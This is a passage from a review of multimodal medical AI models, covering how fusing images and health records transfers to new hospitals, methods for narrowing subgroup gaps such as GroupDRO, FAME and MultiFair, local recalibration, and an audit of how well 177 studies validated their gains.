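In both directions, DISCERN scored about 0.035 higher than the same network with ordinary training. The correction seems to be responsible, because adding the estimated disease state without it gave only 0.788 and 0.782. However, this comparison overstates DISCERN's advantage, since ordinary training worked better in a simpler network. DISCERN scored 0.020 higher than the best of the older methods in one direction and 0.002 lower in the other.

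All the inputs came from health records, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps when a model combines records with images. Zhu and colleagues also call the results exploratory, because they had already looked at some of the test patients in earlier rounds. In their one test with images, an earlier version of DISCERN did worse than ordinary early fusion, with an AUROC of 0.711 compared with 0.738. That test classified Alzheimer's patients from MRI, demographics, behavioural data and genetics, with the oldest patients held back for testing.

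### Lung cancer: added data that hurt

In *AdaFuse*, Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that combining data types improved lung cancer prediction on data from the training source but worsened it at a new site. Their models used a CT scan and clinical variables such as age, smoking history, body mass index and family history. They trained the models on data from an American screening trial and tested them on 858 people in Vanderbilt University's screening programme. The AUROCs are below.

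| Inputs | Trial patients | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| CT alone | 0.732 | 0.771 |
| Clinical variables alone | 0.662 | 0.471 |
| Both, features joined end to end | 0.758 | 0.725 |
| Both, features averaged | 0.755 | 0.706 |
| Both, features multiplied together | 0.735 | 0.590 |
| AdaFuse | 0.762 | 0.749 |

In the trial, adding the clinical variables to CT raised the AUROC by 0.026 with the simplest form of fusion. At Vanderbilt, it lowered the AUROC by 0.046 because the clinical variables no longer predicted better than chance. The most complex form of fusion, which multiplies every CT feature by every clinical one, performed worst.

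The loss is about what simple arithmetic predicts. Treat the CT score and the clinical score as independent and normally distributed, and let d₁ and d₂ be the distances between patients with and without cancer on each, in standard deviations. A model that adds the scores with weights w₁ and w₂ has

d_fused = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²) and AUROC = Φ(d_fused/√2)

The best weights are proportional to the distances in the training data. The trial AUROCs give weights of 0.88 for CT and 0.59 for the clinical variables. At Vanderbilt the distances were 1.05 and −0.10, but the weights stayed the same, so the formula gives an AUROC of 0.72, compared with the observed 0.725. With these weights, the clinical variables would have needed an AUROC of about 0.59 at Vanderbilt for fusion to match CT alone. An added data type can therefore lower the AUROC even when it still predicts better than chance.

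AdaFuse is meant to avoid this by choosing data types one at a time for each patient and stopping when it has enough information. It lost less accuracy than any fixed form of fusion, but at Vanderbilt it was still less accurate than using only CT for every patient. It had learned when to use the clinical variables by training on trial patients, for whom those variables were useful.

Only about 24 of the 858 people (2.8%) had cancer, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.042, nearly the whole difference between CT and simple fusion. The sharp fall in AUROC for the clinical variables is harder to explain by chance. A rough 95% interval for their AUROC at Vanderbilt is 0.36 to 0.59, although the trial figure was also imprecise, with only 28 cancers in the test set. Qu and colleagues do not establish why the AUROC fell.

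### Fused models that kept their accuracy

Other studies have found that fused models remain accurate at a new hospital. In *A transformer-based multi-modal fusion framework for laryngeal lesion classification using contact endoscopy*, Duan and Li (2026) classified growths in the larynx as benign or malignant. They developed their models on 230 patients at two centres and tested them on 70 at a third.

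| Inputs | Accuracy, internal | Accuracy, third centre | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical variables | 71.3% | 68.7% | 2.6 |
| Texture and shape measurements from the images | 84.2% | 81.4% | 2.8 |
| Image network (ConvNeXt) | 87.6% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| Image network (Swin) | 86.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Image network (EfficientNet) | 85.7% | 83.1% | 2.6 |
| All combined | 93.8% | 91.4% | 2.4 |

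Two of the image networks lost less accuracy than the fused model, although Duan and Li write that the fused model generalised substantially better than every single-modality approach. These differences mean little, because one patient out of 70 changes accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The better argument for fusion is that the fused model was still the most accurate at the third centre, by almost 6 points.

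Even so, this was an easy test of transfer. All three centres used the same type of endoscope at the same magnification, and their patients barely differed in age, smoking or the share with cancer (43–44%). Because patient selection and measurement shifted so little, an added data type had few ways to introduce errors. The clinical variables also included tumour stage, which the paper lists for all 300 patients even though 170 had benign lesions. A benign lesion has no cancer stage, so it is unclear what the model learned from this input or whether a doctor could supply it before the diagnosis.

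A radiotherapy study tested a larger move, from a multi-hospital trial to ordinary care. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted which lung cancer patients would develop pneumonitis (lung inflammation caused by radiation). Their model combined the planning CT scan with a three-dimensional map of the planned dose. After training on 416 trial patients, it had an AUROC of 0.856 in the trial and 0.828 at Mount Sinai without adjustment. A model trained at Mount Sinai reached 0.891.

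A loss of 0.028 is small, but the 95% interval for the Mount Sinai figure runs from 0.71 to 0.92. The published percentages imply that 36 patients there developed pneumonitis, and that the transferred model identified 24 of them.

This doesn't show that fusion was the reason the model transferred, because Yang and colleagues did not train a single-modality model on the trial and then test it at Mount Sinai. Fusion appeared to help enormously within each dataset, since CT alone had an AUROC of only 0.386 in the trial and 0.392 at Mount Sinai, and dose alone had 0.568 and 0.571. But the CT model is a poor baseline. An AUROC of 0.386 is reliably worse than guessing, and reversing the model's ranking would give 0.614, which suggests a fault in how the researchers trained or tested it.

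The choice of inputs may matter more. Planned dose is a physical quantity in standard units, so it should mean nearly the same thing at any hospital. Yang and colleagues left out smoking history, lung function and other illnesses, partly because the two sources recorded them inconsistently. Leaving these out avoided one source of measurement shift, but it also removed factors that probably affect a patient's risk.

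Kim and Hwang (2026), in *CRUX*, found that clinical details could improve a fused model's predictions at a new hospital, the opposite of the Vanderbilt result. They predicted survival in 2,157 lung cancer patients from five hospitals and used one hospital, with 446 patients, only for testing. Combining CT scans directly with tissue slides made predictions worse at that hospital. The researchers then added a sentence stating the patient's age, sex, smoking history and tumour location, and let the two kinds of image exchange information only through the numerical form of that text. The C-index at the held-out hospital rose to 0.761, the best of any combination, even though the text alone was the weakest predictor.

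Kim and Hwang's explanation is that standardised clinical terms mean the same thing at every hospital, while scanners and stains differ. This is plausible for measurement shift, but standardised terms don't protect against selection shift. In Zhu and colleagues' example, every hospital could record age perfectly and the rule "old means ill" would still fail. At Vanderbilt, age and smoking history were among the variables that stopped working. Results from one held-out hospital can't show which outcome is more typical.

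### The same variables, but different data

Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, directly tested whether common definitions are enough. Their model used health records alone to predict the average blood pressure of intensive care patients. They trained it on 7,167 patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the MIMIC-IV database, and tested it on 1,060 in eICU. Their main measure was R², the share of variation in blood pressure that the model explains. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and a negative value means it does worse.

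| Inputs | R² in MIMIC-III | R² in eICU |
|---|---|---|
| 22 variables | 0.248 | −0.024 |
| 16 variables available in both databases | 0.214 | −0.115 |

These figures are for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. An obvious explanation for the 22-variable model's failure is that eICU lacked six of its variables, which the researchers filled in with typical values from MIMIC-III. This doesn't explain the 16-variable model's failure, because its inputs were basic variables, such as age, sex, heart rate, temperature, sodium and creatinine, with the same definitions in both datasets and little missing data.

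Azam and Singh's conclusion that the smaller set did worse is doubtful, because its typical error was lower (17.3 mmHg, compared with 18.7). The lower error and the worse R² can both be right only if blood pressure varied less among the patients in the second test, so the two R² values are not directly comparable. This doesn't affect the main finding, since neither model was useful in eICU.

Several attempts to improve the predictions achieved little. Giving more weight to training patients who resembled eICU patients left R² at −0.141. Rescaling the predictions raised it to 0.024 at best, but the researchers fitted the rescaling on MIMIC-III patients. A hospital that rescaled with its own patients' blood pressures might do better.

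Hospitals can also get different values for a variable they define in the same way. The databases differed greatly in how often they recorded vital signs. The 16-variable model didn't use that frequency as an input, but it did use the standard deviation of each patient's heart rate. If one hospital stores a reading every five minutes and another stores one nurse-checked reading an hour, the first will capture brief spikes that the second misses, so the same patient would have a different standard deviation at each.

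### When to expect an extra data type to help

These studies do not show that either records or images generally transfer better. X-rays revealed which hospital they came from in Zech and colleagues' study, clinical variables failed at Vanderbilt, and similar clinical variables helped in Kim and Hwang's study. Transfer depends on whether the link between the input and the disease stays the same and, if it changes, how heavily the model relies on that input.

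The formula from the lung cancer example estimates how far one model's accuracy can fall before fusion stops helping. Suppose an image model and a record model each have an AUROC of 0.75 at the development hospital and make independent errors. Fusing them with equal weights gives 0.83. If the image model still scores 0.75 at a new hospital, fusion still beats the image model alone as long as the record model scores above about 0.61. The record model's accuracy has less room to fall when both models depend on the same shortcut, because their errors are then no longer independent.

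An extra data type is most likely to help when it measures something the first one misses and does so in the same way at every hospital. Planned radiation dose should meet both conditions. A data type that predicts little by itself can also help the model interpret another measurement. For example, age can help it interpret brain volume, provided that the training data include enough old people without the disease and young people with it to separate the effects of age and disease.

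Some information is available only when measurements are considered together. Zhu and colleagues describe two measurements that tend to rise together in one disease state (correlation +0.8) and move in opposite directions in the other (−0.8). Either measurement alone gives an error rate of 50%. A model that uses both can reduce the error rate to 20%, but late fusion cannot, because it combines two separate predictions that are each no better than chance.

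Harm is more likely when an input reflects how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order, how often nurses record vital signs or which codes the billing department prefers. Such inputs often predict well at the development hospital. For example, a D-dimer order there shows that a doctor suspected a clot. At a hospital that orders the test for everyone with chest pain, the order is much weaker evidence of that suspicion, but the model gives it the same weight.

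Before adopting a fused model, a hospital can check for this by running the full model and each single-modality version on its own past patients. The main difficulty is having enough cases. At Vanderbilt, the check would have favoured CT alone, but 24 cancers were too few to settle the choice.

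## Can training remove the gaps, and does the correction hold elsewhere?

A developer who finds a gap between subgroups can change how the model is trained or how its scores are turned into decisions. Several methods narrow gaps among patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, but doing so at a new hospital is harder.

### How the main methods work

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose group A makes up 90% of patients and group B 10%, and training could produce any of three models with these error rates.

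| Model | Group A | Group B | Average over patients | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% | 14.6% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

Ordinary training favours model 1. Reweighting counts each patient in group B nine times, which gives both groups equal influence and favours model 2. Resampling has the same effect by including those patients more often in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the error rate of whichever group has the highest, so it favours model 3. Model 3 removes the gap, but its error rate is 5 points higher than model 2's for group A and 1 point lower for group B.

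Adversarial training tries to hide the patient's group from the model. One network extracts features from the image and predicts the disease, while a second network tries to work out the patient's group from those features. The first network learns to minimise

error in predicting disease − λ × the second network's error in predicting the group

where λ sets how much hiding the group matters. The usual version, DANN, hides the group across all patients together. A variant, CDANN, hides it separately among ill patients and among well ones.

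A developer can also keep the trained model unchanged and give each group its own threshold, or its own formula for converting scores into risks. In the first section's worked example, a lower threshold for group B equalised sensitivity. These adjustments take little work, but the software needs each new patient's group as an input, and the right threshold may differ at another hospital.

### Chest X-rays: fair in Boston, less reliably elsewhere

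The reference experiment is in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the group that later tested CheXzero. The group used about 854,000 chest X-rays from six public collections: Boston, Stanford, NIH, Spanish, Vietnamese and a smaller American one, SIIM. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, one for each combination of four labels (fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung, enlarged heart and "no finding"), four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, or sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The methods were ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, DANN, CDANN and a general technique that averages a network's weights over time.

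They measured gaps between patient groups in how often the model missed disease, using the underdiagnosis rate for "no finding" and the share of ill patients missed for the other three labels. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points. The researchers also tested how well a small classifier could predict each patient's group from a model's image features. The gap in missed disease tended to be larger when the classifier's predictions were more accurate, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations they highlight.

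The corrections worked on other Boston patients. Ordinary models had an age gap of about 20 points for an enlarged heart, and GroupDRO and DANN could close it with a similar AUROC. But as expected from the impossibility results in the first section, "no finding" models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger calibration gaps between groups (correlation −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race).

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on the other five collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the age gap in Boston correlated at 0.98 with the age gap elsewhere. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, five had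 a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5. In the other eight, fairness carried over moderately or well, which is a better result than the paper's heading "Local fairness does not transfer" suggests.

A gap can appear even when a model starts out fair, because a new hospital may affect one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + change in error for group 1 − change in error for group 2

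In one example, a model trained at Stanford had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The researchers say they chose thresholds separately for each dataset, so resetting a single threshold for all patients does not seem to be enough to prevent such gaps.

A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will buy the model. Yang and colleagues therefore asked which measurement in Boston best identified a model that would be fair elsewhere. They compared eight rules for choosing among models with a satisfactory AUROC, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and grouping. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about demographics gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN did best among the training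 methods.

The adversarial models' advantage is less certain than it looks. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, a report by the researchers' own university, Trafton describes them as only slightly fairer on new patients than models trained to improve results for the worst-off group. The published p-values are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but a rank test on 42 results per method cannot give a value below 10⁻²⁵. The researchers probably counted random resamples of the same results as new data, as seems to have happened in the CheXzero study. The evidence on race is also thin. Only eight of the 42 combinations involve it, because Stanford's was the only outside dataset that recorded race.

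An earlier version of the paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), also reports results for eye and skin images. In 6,800 eye images, the share of retinal disease missed differed by 43 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, but by only 3 points between women and men. In 32,259 skin images, the gaps were under 2 points. Corrections again narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUROC, but the researchers tested them only on images from the same collections, so their evidence on transfer comes only from chest X-rays.

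### Why hiding the patient's group can backfire

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing as much demographic information as possible is the wrong goal, although these results might seem to recommend it. If a model's features have the same distribution in every group, the model must flag the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity.

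Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and a model can recognise it perfectly but must flag 15% of each. In the first group it misses 5 of every 20 ill patients, and in the second it flags 5 healthy people out of every 100. Sensitivity is 75% in one group and 100% in the other. No method can avoid this cost, because any model that satisfies demographic parity obeys

error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ difference in disease rates

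Hiding the group separately among ill and well patients, as CDANN attempts, avoids that problem and, if it succeeds, produces equalised odds. The correction should also hold at a hospital where the disease is more common in one group, as long as ill patients there look like ill patients at the first hospital. But it still conflicts with calibration and can erase real differences. If one group's patients usually arrive with more advanced disease, the model has to treat severe cases in that group like milder cases in another.

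Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on five standard non-medical datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The table shows results for two of the non-medical datasets. The gap is in equalised odds, so 0 means the groups have equal error rates.

| Training | AUROC, Adult | Gap, Adult | AUROC, Dutch | Gap, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Group hidden across everyone | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
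| Group hidden within each outcome | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

Hiding group membership across all patients made the models less accurate and less fair. This appears to contradict DANN's success on X-rays, but Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information they target. They suggest that earlier studies saw benefits because the removal was incomplete. If so, developers can use demographic information in a model's features as a warning sign when choosing between equally accurate models, but should not try to remove it entirely through training. The adversarial correction that narrowed the age gap in the INSPECT audits should also be treated with caution, since the auditors tested it on patients from the same hospital.

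### FAME: weighting each data type by its fairness

Multimodal models offer another option, because a developer can reduce the influence of whichever data type causes the most uneven errors. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* does this with structured records, clinical notes and demographic details. At each round of training, FAME makes a prediction from each data type alone and calculates, for every group,

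(group's error rate − overall error rate) / max(overall error rate, 1 − overall error rate)

It combines these values into one unfairness score per data type, ignoring whether a group does better or worse than average. It then increases each data type's weight by

0.5 × (highest unfairness score − this data type's score)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The least fair data type gets no increase, so its share shrinks. FAME also adds a penalty for uneven errors to the training objective and learns a "gate" that turns individual features up or down.

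The researchers tested it on 33,721 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, grouped by age, ethnicity and insurance. The table shows the average difference between groups in sensitivity and false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Notes alone | All data, equal weights | Fairness weights, no gate | Full FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 4.8 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
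| Mechanical ventilation | 2.8 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Long stay | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The paper reports average reductions of 76% on this measure and 57% on its own measure of uneven errors, compared with equal weights. The result for long stays inflates both averages. FAME predicted long stays from the first day's data with an AUROC of 1.00, which is implausibly high and suggests that the inputs somehow revealed the answer. A perfect model has no gaps, so this result provides no evidence about fairness.

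For the other two outcomes, the fairness weights without the gate were no better than equal weights. One possible reason is that FAME evaluates each data type with a small classifier that it never trains, so the classifier's errors may have little to do with what that data type contributes. The first two columns also show that combining all the data with equal weights produced larger gaps than using the notes alone. All the patients came from one Boston hospital, and nobody has reported a test of FAME at another.

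### MultiFair: adjusting how fast each part learns

A network learns in small steps, each based on a batch of patients. Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MultiFair*, change the size of those steps for two reasons. One data type may learn quickly and leave the other undertrained, so MultiFair takes larger steps for the data type whose AUROC is changing least. One group may also have a lower AUROC than the others. When the difference between the best and worst groups passes a set limit, MultiFair gives each group a factor

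1 + δ × (average AUROC of the groups − this group's AUROC) / limit

where δ controls the strength. With δ at 0.5 and a limit of 0.05, a group 0.02 below the average has a factor of 1.2, and a group 0.02 above it has a factor of 0.8. MultiFair then averages the factors over the patients in the batch and multiplies the step by the result.

This part of the method has less effect than its description suggests. In a batch with equal numbers from each group, the factors average exactly 1, however large the gap between groups. If most of the batch comes from the better-served group, the average falls below 1 and the whole network learns more slowly. MultiFair also directly penalises AUROC differences between groups, and this penalty probably reduces the gap more than the factors do.

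Zubair and colleagues used two Harvard glaucoma datasets of 10,000 patients each and the Stanford chest X-rays, where the two data types were front and side views. One glaucoma dataset pairs two kinds of eye scan. The other pairs eye images with clinical notes, and the FairCLIP researchers also used it. These results come from that second glaucoma dataset, and the AUROC is from the models built to compare women and men.

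| Model | AUROC | AUROC gap by sex | AUROC gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone (VGG) | 0.823 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Notes alone (BERT) | 0.871 | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| Both, simple fusion (EfficientNet) | 0.892 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| Both, data types balanced (OGM) | 0.895 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| MultiFair | 0.913 | 0.021 | 0.033 |

MultiFair was the most accurate and had the smallest gap by race, though simple fusion had a smaller gap by sex. The improvement by race, from 0.044 to 0.033, is small compared with the uncertainty. The test set contained only 158 Asian patients, the group with the highest AUROC, and an AUROC estimated from that many patients could be off by about 0.04. The researchers repeated the training six times but always tested on the same patients, so their significance tests don't cover this uncertainty.

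At 90% specificity, the gap in sensitivity between men and women was 3.1 points with MultiFair and 3.9 points with simple fusion, and MultiFair had higher sensitivity for both sexes. Results at one fixed threshold for everyone were less consistent. In the dataset with two kinds of eye scan, the share of patients flagged differed between racial groups by 16 points with MultiFair and 10 points with an older fairness method. MultiFair also needs a separate model for each characteristic, so a hospital would have to choose between the version trained for sex and the one trained for race. Zubair and colleagues leave testing at other institutions to future work.

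### Synthetic X-rays

Another approach is to create artificial training data for patient groups that are scarce in the real data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes RoentGen-v2, a model that generates chest X-rays from a written description. Its developers trained it on about 67,000 Boston X-rays, each paired with the patient's age, race and sex and the radiologist's conclusions. They then generated 565,154 artificial X-rays by taking the real reports and varying the patient's sex and race. The real training set had 45,102 X-rays from White patients and 2,452 from Asian patients, while the artificial set had 155,728 and 97,903.

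Other software checked whether each artificial image matched the requested age, sex and race. The developers discarded 9.4% of the descriptions when their images repeatedly failed this check, nearly all because the race did not match.

They trained a disease classifier on the artificial X-rays first and then on 66,000 real ones. Its AUROC in Boston was 0.798, compared with 0.772 for a classifier trained only on the real X-rays. It also scored higher on all four outside collections, for example 0.726 compared with 0.661 on the NIH data. The table shows gaps between the best and worst groups on outside data.

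| Test data and groups | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, artificial first | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, artificial first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| Stanford, sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.346 |
| NIH, sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
| Spain, sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490 |

The paper reports that AUROC gaps outside Boston fell by 16.0% on average. That figure averages the four percentage changes, including a 6.8% increase in Spain, where the gap was already largest. The average gap itself fell by only about 10%. Underdiagnosis gaps fell more consistently, by 19–23% in every row, but the gap in Spain is still 49 percentage points.

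This is still the most encouraging result on transfer, because the AUROC improved in every group on these outside data. However, all the artificial sets were balanced by race, so the experiment can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of having far more images. The classifier used only X-rays, and a multimodal version would need artificial health records that match each artificial image.

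### Glaucoma records: from Michigan to Stanford

In *Ensemble learning to enhance accurate identification of patients with glaucoma*, Mungle, Naderalvojoud and colleagues (2025) tested a multimodal correction at a second hospital. Their models identify glaucoma patients from the latest clinical note and 82 structured items, such as billing codes, medicines and eye examination findings. They trained the models on patients from the University of Michigan and tested them on 828 patients at Stanford. Among patients with glaucoma, 21% were Black and 7% were Asian at Michigan, while under 3% were Black and 34% were Asian at Stanford.

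The best model averaged two versions, one trained after removing some patients without glaucoma and the other after adding artificial patients with it. Only 10% of the Michigan patients had glaucoma, so these changes balanced the numbers with and without the disease, but not the demographic groups. The researchers hoped this would also improve fairness. The last column shows the difference in error rates between racial groups, where 0 means the rates are equal.

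| Model | AUROC, Michigan / Stanford | Sensitivity, Michigan / Stanford | Race gap, Michigan / Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.939 / 0.909 | 70% / 38% | 0.75 / 0.28 |
| Structured data and notes | 0.954 / 0.891 | 78% / 52% | 0.71 / 0.30 |
| The same with resampling | 0.976 / 0.893 | 96% / 60% | 0.54 / 0.29 |

Resampling seemed to reduce the race gap in Michigan, but at Stanford the gap was almost the same with all three models. Adding notes raised the AUROC in Michigan but lowered it slightly at Stanford, where the typical note length was different. With the same 50% threshold for every model, adding notes increased sensitivity at both hospitals. At Stanford, this was partly because the model with notes flagged about 128 patients, compared with 88 for the model without them.

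The smaller race gap at Stanford doesn't show that fairness improved there. Based on the published percentages, about 23 patients in the Michigan test set had glaucoma, perhaps five of them Black, and at most five of Stanford's 189 glaucoma patients were Black. Resampling gives a 95% interval for the race gap of 0.04 to 1.00 in Michigan and 0.07 to 0.68 at Stanford. Neither sample can show how well the model works for Black patients, which limits the comparison as a test of transfer between populations.

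There were enough patients to compare the sexes, and the researchers found a difference at Stanford that they had not found in Michigan. Among Stanford patients with glaucoma, the model's median probability of disease was 0.82 for men and 0.56 for women.

### What a hospital can do with its own patients

In Trafton's report, Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the chest X-ray study, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients, and to train models on their own data if they have enough. Some smaller changes fall between those two options and need less data than training does.

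The smallest is recalibration, which leaves the ranking of patients unchanged and corrects their predicted risks:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The hospital chooses a to correct risks that are too high or too low overall, and b to correct risks that are too extreme or too cautious. Glaucoma was more common in the Stanford sample (23%) than in the Michigan sample (10%). If a model was well calibrated in Michigan and nothing else differed, the correction would be a = 0.99 and b = 1, which would raise a predicted risk of 27% to 50%. Without the correction, many Stanford patients who should be above a 50% threshold would fall below it.

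Estimating *a* takes relatively few patients. If 100 of 1,000 local patients have the disease, the hospital can estimate its average risk to within about 2 percentage points. For a group with 10 cases among 100 patients, the margin is about 6 points, so a separate correction could easily make predictions for that group worse.

The next step is to reset the threshold, but it is hard to guess whether to raise or lower it. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, while sensitivity usually stayed above 85%. The glaucoma model instead kept a specificity of about 95% at Stanford, close to the Michigan figure, but its sensitivity fell by 35 points. A lower threshold could have recovered some of that sensitivity. By a rough calculation from the AUROC, raising it from 60% to 80% would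 have lowered specificity to about 82%. No threshold could restore the Michigan results, because the model ranked patients less accurately at Stanford.

Setting a threshold for each group takes far more data. Measuring a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points requires about 200 ill patients in that group. If 10% of patients have the disease and the group makes up 3% of the hospital's patients, the hospital must collect confirmed diagnoses for about 67,000 people. It should also choose the threshold on one set of patients and check it on another, or the result will look better than it is.

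Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on local data, can improve the ranking itself. In the synthetic X-ray study, a classifier first trained on artificial images needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on 66,000. Those real X-rays and the ones used to create the artificial images all came from Boston, so a different hospital might need more. *SWiFT* (2025), a fine-tuning method, used 14,950 X-rays to reduce sex bias in an already trained chest X-ray model and 10,360 to reduce age bias. Fine-tuning can also teach a model local shortcuts, such as using the difference between portable and fixed scanners at Mount Sinai, so the hospital still needs to test the model on separate patients.

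None of these corrections is permanent, because patients, machines and recording habits keep changing. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the model's results, both overall and for each group, and what happens to patients afterwards. To measure sensitivity, the hospital must find out how many of the patients the model cleared were ill, for example by having doctors review a random sample of them.

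Monitoring a small group takes a long time. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% with reasonable confidence takes about 110 ill patients from that group. A hospital that sees five such patients a month would need almost two years, though hospitals using the same model could pool their results and find the problem sooner.

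## How thoroughly have these models been validated?

Most published tests of multimodal models use existing patient records, often from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. A hospital that must pay for an extra scan or genetic test needs to know whether the added data would still improve predictions for its own patients, and whether better predictions would change their treatment.

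### An audit of 177 studies

In *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, Feng (2026) checked how often researchers answer those questions in 177 studies. Each study compares a multimodal model with at least one model that uses fewer data types. Of the 177 studies, 81 came from an earlier systematic review that searched for research up to January 2025.

The other 96 came from 926 newer records in PubMed, a database of medical research. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, and Feng sampled 120 of the 386 records it accepted and 50 of the 540 it rejected. Sampling the rejected records was worthwhile because many papers make the comparison only in the full text, and 13 of the 96 studies came from them. Feng weighted the newer studies to represent all 926 records, so the percentages for them are estimates. A second reviewer recoded 36 studies and agreed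 with Feng on at least 88.6% of them for every type of evidence.

The multimodal model beat the best available simpler model in about 89% of studies. Among the 127 studies that reported AUROCs for both models, the median gain was 0.042, and half of the gains were between 0.020 and 0.100. The largest gain, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image model had an AUROC of 0.26, far worse than guessing.

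The gain from combining data types depends on which single-type model the combined model is compared with. In RadFusion, the gain over the model trained on CT scans alone was six times the gain over the model trained on patient records alone.

Feng found the same pattern across studies. The gain averaged 0.046 in studies that fitted a separate model for every data source, and 0.080 in the rest. After adjustment for test-set size, external testing and publication period, the difference was 0.030 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.056).

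Feng also examined 78 of the studies that had fitted every model. Leaving out the strongest single-source model would have raised their average gain from 0.046 to 0.108. Removing the best competitor can never make a gain smaller, but the size of this increase shows how much a missing comparison can matter.

A good model also leaves less room for improvement. The median gain was 0.127 when the simpler model's AUROC was 0.70 or less, and 0.023 when it was above 0.90. When a paper reports only the gain, readers can't judge it because they don't know the simpler model's AUROC.

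The table shows how many studies provided each kind of evidence.

| Evidence in the study | Older studies | Newer studies (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for every data source | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Uncertainty of the gain | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Gain tested at another site or in another population | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Calibration | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Usefulness for decisions | 9.9% | 24.1% |
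| Performance with a whole data type missing | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Cost or burden of the added data | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Prospective test | 0% | 0% |

The wider search for newer studies may partly explain the fall in the first row. Among the newer studies whose records the language model had accepted, 55.4% had a separate model for every source, still below the older figure.

A study counted as testing the multimodal model's gain over the simpler model elsewhere only if it ran both on outside patients. Testing only the multimodal model can't show that an added data type has stopped helping, as the clinical variables did at Vanderbilt's lung screening programme. Studies that tested both models on outside patients reported gains of about the same size as other studies. However, Feng took each gain from the study's main test set, which was not always the outside one, so this comparison doesn't show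 how much of the gain persisted in outside patients.

Only 12 of the 177 studies tested the model with a whole data type missing, a common situation in practice.

In a prospective test, the model makes its predictions as patients arrive, before anyone knows the outcome. Sixteen studies recruited their patients prospectively, but all ran the model afterwards, so they can't show whether the data would have arrived in time or whether doctors would have acted on the result.

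### Benefit on paper

Most of the studies that assessed usefulness for decisions did so with a measure called net benefit. It counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for those it wrongly flags:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold. The ovarian tumour model from the first section used a threshold of 10%, so the penalty for each false positive is one-ninth (0.1/0.9) of the credit for each cancer found.

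Out of 894 women, the model flagged 414 who had cancer and 164 who had benign tumours. Its net benefit was therefore 0.463 − 0.183/9 = 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating on every woman. The difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary operation without missing any more cancers.

That figure assumes doctors follow the model exactly, which no retrospective study can check. Even so, an estimated 32% of studies with this kind of analysis stated that their models would improve care or outcomes, compared with 6.5% of studies without one. Overall, 84.0% of the older studies and an estimated 87.7% of the newer ones claimed at least potential clinical usefulness.

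Feng did not record whether studies reported results by sex, age or race. Many test sets were probably too small for such results to be useful. Among the newer studies, the median test set had 150 patients. If 30% of them were ill and a minority group made up a tenth of the total, only four or five ill patients would come from that group.

### ArteraAI: two products with similar names

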